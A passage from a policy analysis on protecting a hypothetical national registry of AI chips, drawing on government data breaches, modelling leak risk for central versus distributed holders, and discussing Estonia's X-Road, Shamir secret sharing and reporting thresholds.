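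Simulated attacks are better evidence in this respect, because the inspector general's office chose BIS before it knew the result and would have had something to report either way. Not every result is public, however. In January 2026 the office finished a similar evaluation of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce bureau. The department insisted that the findings were too sensitive to release, and only a short notice appeared, *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration’s Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026).

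The probability that a spy steals a registry is the probability of getting in multiplied by the probability, once inside, of copying the data before anyone intervenes. For BIS in 2024 and 2025, the second probability was close to 1, since the testers took records from all three networks. Estimating the first would require data on the intrusions that officials like Reid prefer to handle quietly.

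## Leaks through contractors, misconfiguration and mistakes

The dams inventory may have leaked because someone at the Army Corps approved the wrong account. Governments have lost control of much larger registers by giving a supplier's staff too much access, emailing the wrong file or leaving a security gap in a website. A compute registry could leak in the same ways, even if its custodian kept out every foreign intelligence service.

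### Sweden's outsourced registers

The Swedish Transport Agency keeps the national register of vehicles and driving licences. In April 2015 it hired IBM Sweden to take over running its computers from Trafikverket, another government body. IBM planned to use subcontractors in several other countries. Swedish law required security checks on anyone who would handle secret information, but the checks soon fell behind, and Trafikverket was already winding down its service.

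The government later appointed Thomas Bull, a judge on Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, to find out what went wrong. *Granskning av Transportstyrelsens upphandling av it-drift* (Bull, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2018) found that less than a month after the agency signed the contract, its staff drew up a waiver for the director-general, Maria Ågren. It set aside the Security Protection Act, the Personal Data Act, the Publicity and Secrecy Act and the agency's own security guidelines. The staff warned in the document that this risked breaking the law. Ågren signed the waiver, and three more had followed by September.

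Some of the agency's security staff told the inquiry that they had meant the first waiver to show Ågren that the plan was impossible, and that they were surprised when she signed it. Others involved contradicted them. Ågren said she had believed the waivers were permissible temporary exemptions.

Unvetted staff had access from May 2015. At first Trafikverket objected to having them on its premises, so the agency put them in a conference room where they could watch the work on a screen. Later about 30 people at IBM and its subcontractors received administrator accounts without security checks. The agency gave them the same broad permissions Trafikverket's staff had used, which in practice gave access to almost everything except the mainframe and the system for making driving licences. Some of these people worked for a Serbian company the agency had not yet formally approved. When the agency's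 IT security staff would not approve the accounts, the project removed them from the approval process.

In its *Statement about the information in media regarding our IT public procurement*, the Swedish Transport Agency says that all the data stayed in Sweden and that it has no indication of improper disclosure. Neither point is very reassuring, because an administrator in another country can read a database without moving it, and Bull and colleagues note that the agency was not monitoring how people used the systems when IBM took over.

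The inquiry blamed an unrealistic timetable and poor communication, but above all it blamed the agency for not knowing what information it held or how to handle it. One reason was that the people who knew about the secret data would not discuss it, for security reasons. Whoever runs a compute registry could make the same mistake by keeping it so secret that the staff who hire contractors don't know what needs protecting.

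The government dismissed Ågren in January 2017 without giving a reason. In July the public learned that she had been fined 70,000 kronor for carelessness with secret information, according to The Local, an English-language news site. Opposition parties threatened a vote of no confidence, and the interior and infrastructure ministers left the government before the end of the month.

Withholding accounts until the checks were finished would have prevented the exposure but caused a delay. A former director-general told the inquiry that Trafikverket would have had to keep the systems running if the agency had insisted. A manager at Trafikverket said Trafikverket would have needed to know by February 2014. Narrower permissions would have helped with or without a delay, since someone who maintains a network doesn't need to read the records that cross it.

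Some of the companies best able to host a compute registry are also operators that must report to it. If the custodian hired Operator A, the owner of Quarry Road, to host the registry, Operator A's administrators might be able to read the planned training runs of 14 competitors.

### Spreadsheets with hidden contents

In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The official thought it covered about 150 people. According to the BBC's *Government unable to calculate Afghan data breach cost, watchdog says*, the spreadsheet also had a hidden tab, and the leak affected almost 19,000 applicants.

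The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when extracts appeared on Facebook. It then obtained a super-injunction, a court order that also bans reporting of its own existence. The order lasted until July 2025. Meanwhile, the government set up a secret scheme to bring the people most at risk to Britain. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) counts 7,355 people as eligible because of the leak and gives the ministry's cost estimate of about £850 million, or roughly £116,000 each. The auditors had too little evidence to be confident in that estimate, which excludes legal costs and compensation.

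The MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the ministry had lacked adequate systems for managing sensitive personal data and had since suffered 49 more breaches. Their report, *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), also criticises the ministry for using the super-injunction to withhold information from Parliament and the auditors.

The list may have given the Taliban little new information. Paul Rimmer, a retired official who reviewed the case for the ministry in 2025, concluded that the Taliban already had extensive data from the previous Afghan government. Ministers did not have that assessment in 2023 and had to plan for the worst. The custodian of a compute registry would do better to work out how useful each field would be to an adversary before anything leaks.

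The secrecy order also shows how difficult it is to warn people about a leak without alerting an enemy. The ministry could hardly have told almost 19,000 Afghans without the Taliban finding out. A registry's custodian could warn 15 operators in confidence, so it would have less justification for not telling them.

The Police Service of Northern Ireland made a similar mistake in August 2023, when it answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that then went onto a public website. Hidden data in the file gave the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 officers and staff. Dissident republicans, who reject the peace settlement, have repeatedly tried to kill police officers. Six days after the breach, the police said they were assuming that dissidents had the file, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police force issued with £750k fine for “serious” data breach*.

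The Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice* required the force to pay £750,000. The regulator concluded that "simple-to-implement procedures" could have prevented the disclosure.

Hiding a sheet in a spreadsheet removes its tab from view but leaves its data in the file, and any recipient can restore it with a few clicks. The safest approach is to copy the information being released into a new file instead of trimming the original. Saving the sheet in a plain-text format that can hold only one sheet also works. Hidden columns survive that conversion but become visible, so a colleague who opens the file before it is sent will notice them.

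### The gap in Companies House's website

Companies House, which keeps Britain's register of companies, changed the login system for its filing website in October 2025. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, explains in *Companies House WebFiling security breach* that the new system let anyone with a valid login move from their own company's private page into another company's. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) reports that the flaw left the private pages of five million companies open for five months.

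The pages contained directors' home addresses and dates of birth, which the public register does not show in full. A user might also have been able to change these details or file accounts in another company's name. According to *WebFiling security issue*, a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, Companies House confirmed that it identified the problem on 13 March 2026 and that the October update had caused it. Companies House shut the service down and reopened it on 16 March.

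People could have opened the pages of five million companies, but they may have opened far fewer. In an internal inquiry into a mistake of its own, the Department of Homeland Security examined what people had actually opened. Briefly's *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) reports that a programming error gave thousands of users, including private-sector workers and foreign nationals, access to restricted intelligence reports between 15 March and 11 May 2023. It also reports that people without permission opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times, and that 518 of those views came from the private sector. An agency can make such a count only if it keeps records of who opened what.

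A registry website for operators could easily have the flaw that Companies House had. Operator B could log in to file its own report and see Operator A's planned runs or change A's chip count. To prevent this, the server must check on every request whether the user is allowed to access that record. The custodian can also run an automated test before each website update that logs in as each operator and tries to open the others' records. With 15 operators, there are only 210 combinations to try.

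### The copies of one record

A report to the registry does not stay in one place. Suppose that Operator A sends the Quarry Road row and those for its other sites by email, as BIS proposed for its quarterly notices. The copies might then multiply like this:

| Stage | Copies | What each copy covers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's spreadsheet | 3, one for each person preparing it | Operator A's sites | A hidden sheet with information the law did not ask for |
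| Submission | 2, in the sender's and the custodian's mailboxes | Operator A's sites | A mistyped address |
| Contractor's systems | 2, the live database and a test version | All 100 sites | Unvetted administrators, or a test version open to the internet |
| Analysts' extracts | 2 | All 100 sites | Full records behind a published chart |
| Other agencies | 2 | All 100 sites | Someone misusing a recipient's access |
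| Backups | 11, one of each copy above | The same as the original | A lost disc, or old records that nobody deleted |

That makes 22 copies, 12 of which cover the whole country. The live database is only one of them, but it would probably get most of the protection.

The first stage is easy to overlook because the government does not yet hold any data. Operator A's staff would probably prepare their submission from an internal planning file. If that file had a hidden sheet naming the customers at each site, the custodian would receive the list without asking for it and might pass it on without knowing it was there. The custodian could avoid this by accepting only a fixed form with the required fields.

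Once a contractor holds the registry, a leak can expose every operator in it. Contractors' databases are sometimes open to anyone who finds them. In October 2026, a researcher found more than 42 million records in an exposed database tied to CitySourced, whose software local governments use to deal with residents (Quinlan, 2026, *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform*). A month earlier, Slashdot's *220 Million Traveler Records Exposed In Vietnam-Linked APIS Leak* (2026) described a misconfigured database of airline passengers and crew with records going back to 2017. Test databases need particular care because developers often fill them with real records and then forget about them.

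Analysts who publish a dashboard can expose all the records behind it without realising. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) reports that Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, found nearly 50 government dashboards made with Microsoft's Power BI that appeared to have sensitive data behind them. The pages displayed only charts, but anyone who knew how to query them could retrieve the underlying records. At least three federal, state and local agencies confirmed that they had unintentionally made personal information available, including a Texas county whose dashboard covered juvenile justice statistics and a federal health programme for people affected by the September 2001 attacks.

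Microsoft considers this a feature and holds the owners responsible for what they publish. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that "the real risk is assuming hidden data is protected data". In a compute registry, a chart of regional totals could expose all 100 rows behind it. An analyst can avoid that by calculating the totals first and loading only those into the dashboard.

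The safety of sharing a registry with other agencies depends on how carefully each recipient guards its login. In September 2026 somebody misused a small Danish company's lawful access to the national population register. *‘A deeply serious incident’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they made more than 14 million lookups over ten days and obtained records on about 8.8 million people. The company was allowed to look up only people it had identified individually in advance, but the register's software evidently did not enforce that rule. Officials noticed the misuse when they came to bill the company for the searches. A daily limit on lookups would have stopped most of the copying. In November a second theft affected 11,000 people even though Denmark had improved its security, according to Euronews' *Dán CPR-nyilvántartás* (2026).

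In the September breach, the company still could not access the names and addresses of people who had asked the register to protect them, as the register's announcement confirms (Det Centrale Personregister, *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger*, 2026). A compute registry could likewise leave planned runs and security measures out of the version that other agencies see.

Backups and other offline copies can get lost. In 2015, two unencrypted CDs with details of more than five million people in Denmark went by mistake to the Chinese Visa Application Centre in Copenhagen (Martin, 2026, *Data breach at Denmark's national population register exposes 8.8 million people*). The authorities said they had no evidence that anyone had copied them. Ordinary encryption would have been enough here, unlike at OPM, because whoever opened the envelope would not have had the password.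 Backups also make it harder to delete old records, since a row that the custodian removes from the database in June may survive on a disc from May.

### Guarding a hundred rows

The sample row for Quarry Road has roughly 500 characters, so the whole registry would take up about 50 kilobytes and fit easily in one email attachment. The Afghan spreadsheet also fit in one, though it covered almost 190 times as many people as the registry has sites. A small registry is harder to protect from a careless email than OPM's millions of files were, but probably no harder than many lists that governments already handle.

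The registry's small size matters more when someone steals it than when it leaks by accident. The Danish officials noticed 14 million lookups on a bill, but copying the registry would take only 100, which might be a normal week's work for an analyst. An insider could also memorise the addresses and start dates of the three largest runs.

A registry of only 100 sites is small enough for people to check every search and every outgoing file. A second official could approve each search, which would be impractical in a population register that companies query all day, and someone could read every row of a file before it left the building. BIS had no filter on outgoing data during the inspector general's test, and an ordinary filter might miss a registry anyway. But the custodian of such a small registry could program a filter to look for the sites' addresses and coordinates. That would catch an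 official who attached the wrong file, though it would not stop a spy from photographing the screen.

With so few records, the custodian could also avoid making most of the copies. Suppose Operator A delivered its report on an encrypted disc, and the custodian loaded it onto a computer with no network connection, then destroyed the disc. If the custodian's own staff ran that computer and analysts worked at it without taking extracts, eight copies would remain instead of 22: the operator's three, the database and one backup of each. Other agencies would have to ask for an answer instead of receiving a file. They would find this slow, and the custodian would have to refuse requests for exceptions, even from agencies as short of time as the project managers in Sweden.

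## One database or many: how the number of holders changes the risk

Villasenor's warning about a target list assumes the government keeps the whole list in one place. The government could instead leave each record with the operator and ask for it when necessary, or split the records so that several holders must cooperate before anyone can read them. With more holders, a single theft yields less data, but thieves have more places to try. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a partial leak does and whether the holders are likely to be breached together.

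### Measuring a leak

Suppose the custodian of the invented registry has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, and each of the 15 operators has a 10 per cent chance of leaking its own records. Suppose also that leaks are independent, so a leak at one holder doesn't make a leak at another more likely. These figures are invented because nobody has the data to estimate real ones, and 5 per cent may be too low for the custodian, given how easily testers copied records out of BIS.

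The chance that anything leaks is the probability that at least one operator's records get out in a given year. The expected share leaked is the average fraction of the registry that leaks per year, weighted here by chips, so each of the three largest operators counts for 20 per cent and each of the other twelve for about 3.3 per cent. The chance that the whole map leaks is the probability that the records of all 100 sites get out in the same year.

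With one central copy, all of these measures equal 5 per cent, because a thief gets everything or nothing.

If the records stay with the 15 operators, the chance that none of them has a leak in a given year is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 79 per cent. The expected share of records leaked is 10 per cent, since each record has a one-in-ten chance of getting out. The whole map leaks only if all 15 operators fail in the same year, which has a chance of 0.1^15, or one in 10^15. Leaving the records with the operators therefore makes some leak likely in any given year and doubles the average loss, but it practically rules out a leak of the whole map.

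### How harm grows with the share lost

If harm is proportional to the share lost, the central database is safer, with an expected harm of 0.05 against 0.10. But a complete list is worth more than the sum of its parts. A simple way to model this is to make harm grow with the square of the share lost. Losing everything then counts as 1, losing half counts as 0.25, and losing one of the largest operators' records counts as 0.04.

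The centre's expected harm is still 0.05. For the operators, expected harm is the average of the squared share, which equals the square of the average share plus the variance (how much the share varies from year to year). The average share is 0.10, so its square is 0.01. Each operator adds 0.1 × 0.9 times the square of its own share to the variance. The squares add up to about 0.133, so the variance is 0.012 and the expected harm is about 0.022. This is less than half the centre's expected harm, so the operators are the safer choice by this measure.

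Most of that variance comes from the three largest operators. If all 15 were the same size, the expected harm would be 0.016. A country where one company owned most of the chips would gain little from leaving the records with operators, because that company's records would almost be a central database.

The ranking changes when the exponent is a little above 1.4, and no single exponent suits every field. The exponent for chip counts is probably higher than that, since a rival estimating national capacity wants all of the counts. But for planned runs, a thief who wants one company's model weights needs only that company's row, and has a 10 per cent chance of getting it from the operator, compared with 5 per cent from the central database. Spreading the records out looks even worse if any leading developer's plans would do.

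### The operators keep their originals

Operators would keep their own records even if the government built a central database, because Operator A has to know how many chips it has at Quarry Road and when its next run starts. The government is therefore choosing between the operators' records alone and those records plus a central copy. The comparison so far has treated the central database as a replacement for the operators' records.

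| Measure, per year | Central copy alone (not a real option) | Operators alone | Operators plus a central copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that anything leaks | 5% | 79% | 80% |
| Expected share leaked | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Expected harm, squared measure | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Chance that the whole map leaks | 5% | 1 in 10^15 | 5% |

In 5 per cent of years the central copy leaks and the harm is 1. In the other 95 per cent the harm from the operators' own leaks averages 0.022. The average harm across all years is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.022, or about 0.071, more than three times the harm with the operators alone. An extra complete copy adds to the average harm no matter how harm grows with the share lost, so changing the exponent can't reverse this result.

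On the squared measure, the custodian's complete copy adds an amount almost exactly equal to the chance that the custodian leaks it. If the custodian could reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the total harm would fall to about 0.032. But that chance has to cover every complete copy, and emailing reports to a contractor-run database could easily produce a dozen. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent, and the total harm would rise to about 0.13.

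A law might also increase the operators' own risk. They would have chip counts and schedules anyway, but perhaps no single document describing the security at every site. If the law required them to write one, it would create something new to steal, even if the government never took a copy.

### When holders fail together

The one-in-10^15 chance of losing the whole map holds only if breaches at different holders are independent. In practice they aren't, because organisations buy the same software, hire the same contractors and attract the same spies. One flaw, supplier or attacker can therefore compromise many holders at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

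In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service exploited a shared supplier, SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. After breaking into the company and running a trial with test code, it hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds sent out in ordinary updates. Customers who installed updates promptly, which is normally good practice, gave the intruders a way in. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a post by Congress's audit office, reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update and that the Russians then spied on a smaller group of valuable ones. A spy interested in AI would probably include all 15 operators in that smaller group.

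The security company FireEye found the intruders in its own network in November 2020, nine months after they started adding the back door. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a second case from a few months later, in which attackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many organisations run themselves. The attackers left web shells that kept working after the owners had fixed the flaws.

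In May 2023 the ransomware gang Cl0p attacked users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, through a flaw that CISA (2023) called previously unknown. *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, an analysis by the security company Emsisoft, counts 2,773 affected organisations and about 96 million people, though it may count some people more than once. The thefts began by 27 May and MOVEit's maker released a fix on 31 May, so even an organisation that installed the fix at once could already have lost its data.

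Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, found that 84 per cent of the known MOVEit victims were exposed through outside vendors. Some had hired a vendor whose contractor had a subcontractor that used the software. Fifteen operators could each check their own software and still share a weakness through the same accountant or maintenance firm. A registry would also need a program for submitting reports, and if every operator used the same one, a single flaw might expose all their filings.

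The Chinese group Salt Typhoon got into many separate companies without relying on one shared flaw. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of senior politicians. Defense One (2025) reports that the FBI warned at least 600 organisations of the group's interest in their systems, and that the group had targeted about 80 countries.

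The breached companies had a persistent attacker and some poor security practices in common, although Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said in December 2024 that "each victim is unique", according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025) reports that the attackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use any unknown ones. The attackers also moved from one company to another through trusted links between providers. If fifteen operators connected their networks to share a registry, they would create the same kind of links.

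CISA received a report in 2022 warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the intrusions. That may be too optimistic, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses the report described, an old signalling system called SS7, for some early reconnaissance but not to get in.

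T-Mobile largely escaped. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how its staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, the company's security chief and three colleagues cut its cable. The companies' risks were therefore linked, but their outcomes differed. The risk for 15 operators probably also falls somewhere between complete independence and all of them failing at once.

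The model can include this by dividing each operator's 10 per cent risk into a shared part and a private part. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an event that exposes all 15 operators, and that their separate risks make up the rest of the 10 per cent. The expected share leaked is still 10 per cent. The chance of any leak falls from 79 to about 73 per cent, because more of the failures happen together. But the chance of losing the whole map rises from one in 10^15 to 2 per cent, and expected harm on the squared measure rises from 0.022 to about 0.036. If the chance of a shared event were a little under 4 per cent, the operators' records would be no safer by this measure than a central database on its own.

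Adding a central copy would still increase the risk, unless the same event always exposed the custodian too, in which case the thief would already have everything. Operators could reduce the shared part of the risk by choosing different suppliers for mail, remote access and file transfer. But only a few companies make good versions of these products, and a small supplier may have weaker security than a large one.

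### AI-assisted hacking

SC Media has also reported AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure by unidentified attackers. AI probably makes joint failures more likely, mainly by reducing the labour they require. Breaking into 15 networks with different layouts used to take a large team of skilled people. In 2026 AI agents can do much of that work, and copies of the same agent can attack every operator at once. Each network may still be unique, as Greene said, but that protects it less when studying it takes little work.

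AI could raise or lower the risk from shared software flaws. An attacker can use it to search a program like MOVEit for unknown flaws, but the maker can run the same search before release. The period after a fix comes out matters more. Salt Typhoon succeeded with flaws that were already public, and AI shortens the time needed to turn a published flaw into a working attack on everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Operators that take months to update would tend to be breached around the same time, while those that update within hours would lose little.

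Even a small increase in the chance of a shared event would matter. If AI raised that chance from 2 to 4 per cent while each operator's total risk stayed at 10 per cent, expected harm on the squared measure would reach 0.051. This is not a reason to move the records to a central custodian, because the custodian would face the same attackers.

### Estonia's X-Road

Since the early 2000s, Estonia has exchanged government data without a central database, using a system called X-Road that connects registers held by the bodies responsible for them. By December 2020, 200 public bodies and 525 private institutions had joined. Nortal, a software company, puts more recent traffic at about 21 million requests a day among 1,083 organisations. A registry with 15 operators would be far smaller.

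If a compute registry used such a system, an official who needed the chip count for Quarry Road would send a request from the custodian's server directly to Operator A's. Operator A's server would use a certificate to confirm who was asking, then check whether that official's system had permission before replying. As the X-Road project explains, the two sides sign and time-stamp their messages and keep the logs themselves, so neither can later deny what it sent. The central server receives only a hash of each log, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if someone altered the log.

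Each provider also controls who may use its data. This works between a tax office and a population register, but less well between an inspector and a company the inspector suspects of wrongdoing. Operator A could refuse or delay a request, and it would learn from the questions what the government was investigating. The law would have to require prompt answers, and inspectors would still need some evidence held by someone other than the operators.

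Estonia's experience also shows that a distributed system keeps some central parts. Interoperable Europe describes X-Road as having "no single point of failure", because individual exchanges don't pass through a central server. Yet the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Administration and reliability of X-Road* found that the central components had caused a significant interruption, though only one in three years. Whoever runs the network can also see monitoring data for every member. In a compute registry, such data could reveal which operators the government was asking about, even though the answers would not pass through whoever runs the network.

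The auditors were more worried about the members. None of the state bodies they examined checked a private company's security before agreeing to give it data. The companies only promised that their security was adequate. A compute registry built this way would rely on the security of 15 private companies, so the government would need to inspect them.

In July 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded 286,438 official identity photos by exploiting a flaw in a photo delivery service run by the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency in charge of X-Road. He used forged certificates to make each request appear to come from the person in the photo. A supplier reported an unusual number of queries on 16 July, RIA closed the service on 21 July, and police arrested the man two days later.

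RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021) credits the separation of databases with limiting the damage, and that seems right. The thief obtained photos, along with names and identity codes that were available elsewhere, but no other document data. But he got one kind of record for hundreds of thousands of people, because Estonia divides its data by subject and not by person. A government could divide a compute registry the same way, keeping addresses at one agency and planned runs at another. A thief who broke into the second agency would get the dates of every run in the country, but would still have to work out where each one would happen.

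### Losing the only copy

A registry can also fail by becoming unavailable. In September 2025 a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts computer systems for much of South Korea's government. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. The outage affected services including government email and the national emergency number, and only 17.8 per cent of services were working again by 4 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*.

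Of the 96 destroyed systems, only the G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' working files, had no backup at all. An unnamed source said it was too large to back up, which Tom's Hardware found puzzling because data centres routinely store far more. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, meaning a second set of machines ready to take over. Without those machines, officials can't use backed-up data until someone has built a system to run it on. The article also casts doubt on the service's claim that it backed up more than 60 per cent of its systems every day.

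A registry of about 50 kilobytes would be easy to copy. If its only copy burned, the 15 operators could send their current reports again, and the government would recover most rows within days. It would lose any records that only the custodian held, such as old reports and inspectors' notes on missing chips. An operator that had illegally sold some chips since its last report could then report the lower number and claim that it had never reported more.

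The obvious protection is to keep more copies, but every complete copy is another chance of a leak.

### Splitting the record into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) offers a solution to this dilemma. In a three-of-five scheme, five holders each receive a share of the record, and any three of them can recover it by combining their shares. Two holders who combine theirs learn nothing about the record.

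Suppose Operator A wants to split the chip count at Quarry Road, which is 80 when counted in thousands, into shares for five holders. It chooses a prime number larger than 80, say 97, and two random numbers, say 23 and 41. For each holder x, numbered 1 to 5, it calculates 80 + 23x + 41x² and divides the result by 97. The remainder is that holder's share. The first holder's total is 144, which leaves a remainder of 47. The other four shares are 96, 33, 52 and 56. Operator A then deletes the two random numbers.

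The formula describes a curve, and three points are enough to determine it. The secret is the curve's value at x = 0. For the first three holders, the calculation is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third: 141 − 288 + 33 = −114. Adding 97 twice gives the secret, 80. If the third share had been 34 instead of 33, the secret would have been 81. Each of the third share's 97 possible values gives a different secret, so the first two shares alone leave every number from 0 to 96 equally likely.

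Real systems use much larger primes and divide long records into blocks. Shamir intended the method for splitting encryption keys, with the data stored encrypted, but a 50-kilobyte registry is small enough to split directly. Each share need be no larger than the registry, so the five would total about 250 kilobytes.

Suppose that each holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of leaking what it has, and the same chance of losing it.

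| Arrangement | Chance that the registry leaks | Chance that it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five complete copies | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, all needed | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

The 0.12 per cent is the chance that three or more of the five holders leak in the same year. On the squared measure, this risk would add very little to the harm from the operators' own records. The total harm would be about 0.023, compared with 0.071 for an ordinary central copy.

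Common-cause failure would weaken this scheme too. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed all five holders would raise the chance of a leak about ninefold, to roughly 1.1 per cent. The five should therefore use different software and answer to different people. They might be the Commerce Department, the energy statistics agency, a court, the legislature's auditors and a body that the operators choose. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". But any three holders could block access by refusing to cooperate, so the government would have to persuade at least two of the others each time it wanted to read the registry.

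A patient thief could also collect shares over several years. With a 5 per cent annual risk, each share has about a 40 per cent chance of leaking within a decade, and the chance that at least three of the five do is about 32 per cent. Regularly replacing the shares, using new random numbers for the same record, reduces this risk. Old and new shares can't be combined, so if the holders destroy their old ones, the thief has to start again. With new shares every year, the chance that the thief gets three usable shares within the decade falls to about 1.2 per cent.

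None of these figures applies while the holders are reassembling the record. Some cryptographic methods can calculate with the shares without combining them, but an inspector who has to visit Quarry Road needs to read the address. At that moment a complete copy exists on some computer, and anyone who controls that computer can take it. Reassembling the record on only four days a year would not reduce the risk much, because an intruder who stays hidden for months, as at OPM, can wait for one of those days. The holders would do better to bring their shares to a computer that has never had a network connection, and wipe it before they leave.

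## Collecting less and coarser data

If the government collected fewer fields, or recorded them less precisely, even a complete theft of the registry would reveal less. Splitting the registry into shares doesn't have this benefit, because anyone who reassembles them still sees everything. How much the government can leave out depends on what it wants the registry for.

### What each use requires

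| Use | Least detailed record that would serve | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding smuggled chips | Each chip's identifier, registered owner and region | Single chips |
| Noticing a very large training run | A notice from the developer, and a list of operators with enough chips for such a run | Operator totals |
| Planning for emergencies | Power demand in each part of the grid, and a telephone number for each site | Regional totals |
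| Verifying an international agreement | Identifiers, owners and a chip count for each declared site, with addresses for inspectors | Single chips and sites |

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing from a site by counting them. But if a chip turns up in a country that isn't allowed to buy it, they can find out who diverted it only if they have a record of that particular chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the "pause button" proposal, proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Inspectors could not make these comparisons if the registry held only regional totals.

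Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of taking the whole list of identifiers with them. Suppose that smugglers have removed 2,000 of the 80,000 chips at Quarry Road. If an inspector picks 100 identifiers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes random samples of this kind. The full list still has to exist somewhere, but only the 100 sampled identifiers have to leave the building.

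The government needs much less data to notice a very large training run. Honest developers can report when a run passes the threshold, but to catch a dishonest one, the government has to know who owns enough chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 16,000 Model X chips would complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. A list of operators with more than 16,000 chips would therefore include everyone able to do it that fast on their own hardware, and it could leave out addresses.

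Emergency planners care about electricity rather than chips. According to ARI, the body that oversees North American grid reliability issued its rarest level of alert in May 2026, citing how data centres draw power. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says that federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. The utilities already know where these customers are, so a compute registry that copied the information would create another target without helping the planners.

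Treaty verification is the most demanding use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Even with such chips, they expect a registry to be needed so that inspectors can select chips to check for tampering, trace a violation to an owner, and find stockpiles of ordinary chips. A registry would be unnecessary only if the new chips were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if nobody was worried about older chips. They think it very unlikely that all these conditions would be met when states first relied on the technology.

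### Thresholds and size bands

A reporting threshold determines which sites the registry includes. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, the 1-megawatt threshold in the EIA's proposed data centre survey equals about 500 chips, and the utilities' 50-megawatt threshold equals about 25,000. The 2024 BIS threshold was equivalent to 50,000 Model X chips.

Suppose that half of the 100 hypothetical sites have more than 50,000 chips each and average 75,000, while the other half average 25,000. Applying the BIS threshold would remove the 50 smaller sites from the registry, which hold a quarter of the country's chips. Someone who stole the registry would then not get the addresses that are hardest to find by other means, since satellite analysts often miss small sites.

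Collecting less data would leave the government unaware of some important machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicted that the American threshold would miss some clusters able to train the most advanced models but would still identify the main companies. A site with 16,000 chips, less than a third of the threshold, could complete a training run large enough to require reporting in three months.

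An operator could also divide a training run among several small sites. Three sites with 20,000 chips each could together finish 10^26 operations in about 24 days, plus the time lost to communication between them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a divided run needs more hardware in total, so a registry covering most of the world's chips would be hard to evade this way. But an evader could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones and exceed a training threshold unnoticed. Applying the threshold to an operator's total rather than to each site would catch the three small sites without requiring their addresses.

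Aarne and Petrie favour a low threshold because a registry costs little to manage and would make it easier to extend oversight later. They don't account for the harm a breach would cause, which increases with every small site added to the registry.

A registry can list each site's size band instead of its exact chip count. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sorts sites into such bands. Data centres with more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could become monitored facilities, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into shared facilities. An official needs only the band to decide which rule applies. Moving the chips would also shorten the list of sites, but it would make each remaining site a bigger target.

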